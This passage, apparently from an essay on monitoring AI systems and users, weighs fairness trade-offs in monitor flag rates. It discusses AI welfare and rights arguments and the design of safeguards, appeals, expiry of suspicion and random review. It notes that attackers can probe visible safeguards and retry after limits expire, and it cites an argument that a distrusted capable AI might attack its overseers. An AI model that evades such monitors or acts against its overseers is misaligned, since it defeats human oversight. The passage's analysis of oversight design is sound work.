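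Alexandra Chouldechova's "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" (2017) gives a similar result for yes-or-no flags. If b is the base rate, c is the share of bad sessions caught, and v is the share of flags that are right, then

false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × c

The monitor at the start of this section caught 95 percent of bad sessions and had a 1 percent false-alarm rate in both groups, but its flags were right 0.9 percent of the time in the first group and 8.7 percent in the second. The developer could make flags equally reliable by raising the first group's 0.9 percent to 8.7 percent. If the monitor still caught 95 percent of bad sessions, the first group's false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent. Harmless sessions in the second group would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as those in the first.

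The developer could instead keep false alarms at 1 percent in both groups and lower the second group's figure to 0.9 percent, but it would then catch only 9.5 percent of that group's bad sessions. This would make the groups equal by ignoring most of the misbehaviour in the group where it is more common, which would be hard to defend to anyone the misbehaviour harmed.

A common threshold for measured risk is usually the better rule for monitoring, because it doesn't require the developer to overlook a dangerous session or review a safe one to adjust a group's average. It still interrupts honest users of the riskier group more often, though they have done nothing wrong. The developer can reduce that burden by making false alarms less disruptive or the monitor more accurate. As x approaches 1, y approaches 0 in both groups, so better prediction reduces the remaining unfairness.

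### Whether an AI system can be wronged

So far, all the harms of misplaced suspicion have fallen on people. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) that people own robots and determine their goals, so they should not describe robots as persons. She says this dehumanises real people and leads to worse decisions about resources and responsibility. If she is right, a developer that reviews one model more closely than an equally trustworthy one may wrong the model's users or its maker, but not the model itself.

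In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and so might have interests that matter morally. They do not claim that today's systems have such interests, but they want companies to assess the possibility and prepare to treat AI systems with an appropriate level of concern. In "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), Long, Sebo and Toni Sims add that surveillance, constraint and alteration would all raise ethical questions if applied to humans or other animals. They find a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare and look for measures that serve both.

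Neither work sets a standard for dividing checks between models, but requiring proportionality seems a natural extension. Reading an agent's logs would be easy to justify, since it probably does the agent little harm even if the agent has interests. Retraining or deleting a system because of a flag that is right 0.9 percent of the time would be harder to justify. Bryson's view might lead to the same decision in many cases, because needless retraining also wastes money and may take a useful system away from its users. The two views would differ most over an experimental agent that nobody else uses, because a false accusation could harm only the agent.

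A third argument appeals to human safety. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein compare people and a highly capable AI system with its own goals to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side has reason to attack because it expects the other to, although both would do better by cooperating. Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that the systems would benefit from peaceful trade. By the same reasoning, a system under permanent suspicion would have little to gain from behaving well.

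There is some evidence that suspicion has this effect on people. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006) describes an experiment in which one participant could force another to contribute a minimum amount. Most contributors gave less when the other participant set a minimum, and many who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust.

It is unclear whether this applies to current AI systems, which usually don't remember how a developer treated them. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns systems that pursue lasting goals strategically. It also doesn't require light monitoring, since human trading partners routinely audit each other. The argument gives a developer more reason to make the consequences of a system's good and bad conduct predictable than to check the system less often.

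### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Stated reasons

A user who knows why a system refused a request can rephrase it, use another tool or complain. But an explanation can also help an attacker learn what to avoid. Anthropic gave this as its reason for hiding Fable 5's restriction on AI development. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them, and that it could target hidden ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. When it made the restriction visible, it warned that false positives might increase.

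The hidden version may therefore have interrupted fewer people, but those it affected couldn't know that their answers were worse, so they couldn't appeal and might have built a product on bad advice. A developer can limit what attackers learn by stating only the category of concern. OpenAI does something like this when its interface returns the error code "cyber_policy" without revealing which words or actions triggered it.

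#### Appeal

Appeals can correct mistakes and provide evidence about how often the monitor is wrong, but reviewing them takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes to review, they would have occupied more than 70 people full time. Dishonest users can appeal too, and a developer that reinstated accounts too readily would let some of them return.

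OpenAI has at times relied on users to help correct false suspicion. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, describes how users whose requests had been rerouted to a weaker model could regain access by verifying their identity. This is quick for the developer, but honest users have to give up some privacy because of the developer's error. OpenAI recognised that verification would not suit everyone and planned to judge most requests separately instead of restricting whole accounts, so an isolated false alarm would affect only one answer.

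A model can't appeal for itself under any of these procedures. If a developer excludes a version from high-stakes work, the version's maker or the team that wants to use it would have to object. The developer could help by telling them which result led to the exclusion and letting them propose a new test.

#### Expiry

OpenAI's temporary limits on suspected cyber misuse end after seven days, and users who need access sooner can contact support. The expiry date caps the harm to wrongly suspected users whom nobody clears, but it also lets attackers try again. If OpenAI's systems always caught a particular attacker after one day of activity, that attacker could still be active one day in eight, or about 46 days a year. A permanent ban would stop the account after the first day, though the attacker might open another. An honest user banned by mistake might lose years of work.

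Suspicion could instead expire as evidence accumulates. In the example at the start, one flag multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by 95. Suppose a careful review of a customer's later sessions would expose a bad customer half the time and never implicate an honest one. Each clean review would then halve the odds, so seven clean reviews, if independent, would more than cancel the flag. But someone must do the reviews, and a developer that never got round to them would leave the suspicion in place indefinitely, so a time limit is useful as a backstop.

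The developer could set a date on which a model version's exclusion expires unless someone renews it with new evidence. Anthropic's broad biology block on Fable 5 lasted about two months before the company narrowed it. Anthropic had always intended to refine the block, but users would have known how long to wait if it had set a deadline.

#### Reviewing what nobody flagged

Reviewing unflagged sessions shows what a monitor misses, and can also show whether distrust of a group is justified. In the double-standard example, the 1,500 extra reviews of family B would find about 15 bad sessions, or 1 percent. This would be good evidence that the distrust of B's maker was unfounded, but the developer needs a matching sample from family A to see whether it has missed bad sessions there.

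Such a sample needn't be huge when misbehaviour is fairly common. If family A's supposedly low-risk sessions were bad 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, 300 random reviews would find about 15 bad ones instead of 3. Rarer faults take many more reviews to find. In a group with 100 bad sessions in a million, 10,000 random reviews would on average find one bad session, and the other 9,999 would intrude on harmless work. Automatic monitors can do most of this reading and pass only the sessions that look bad to people, but customers with confidential data may object to either kind of review.
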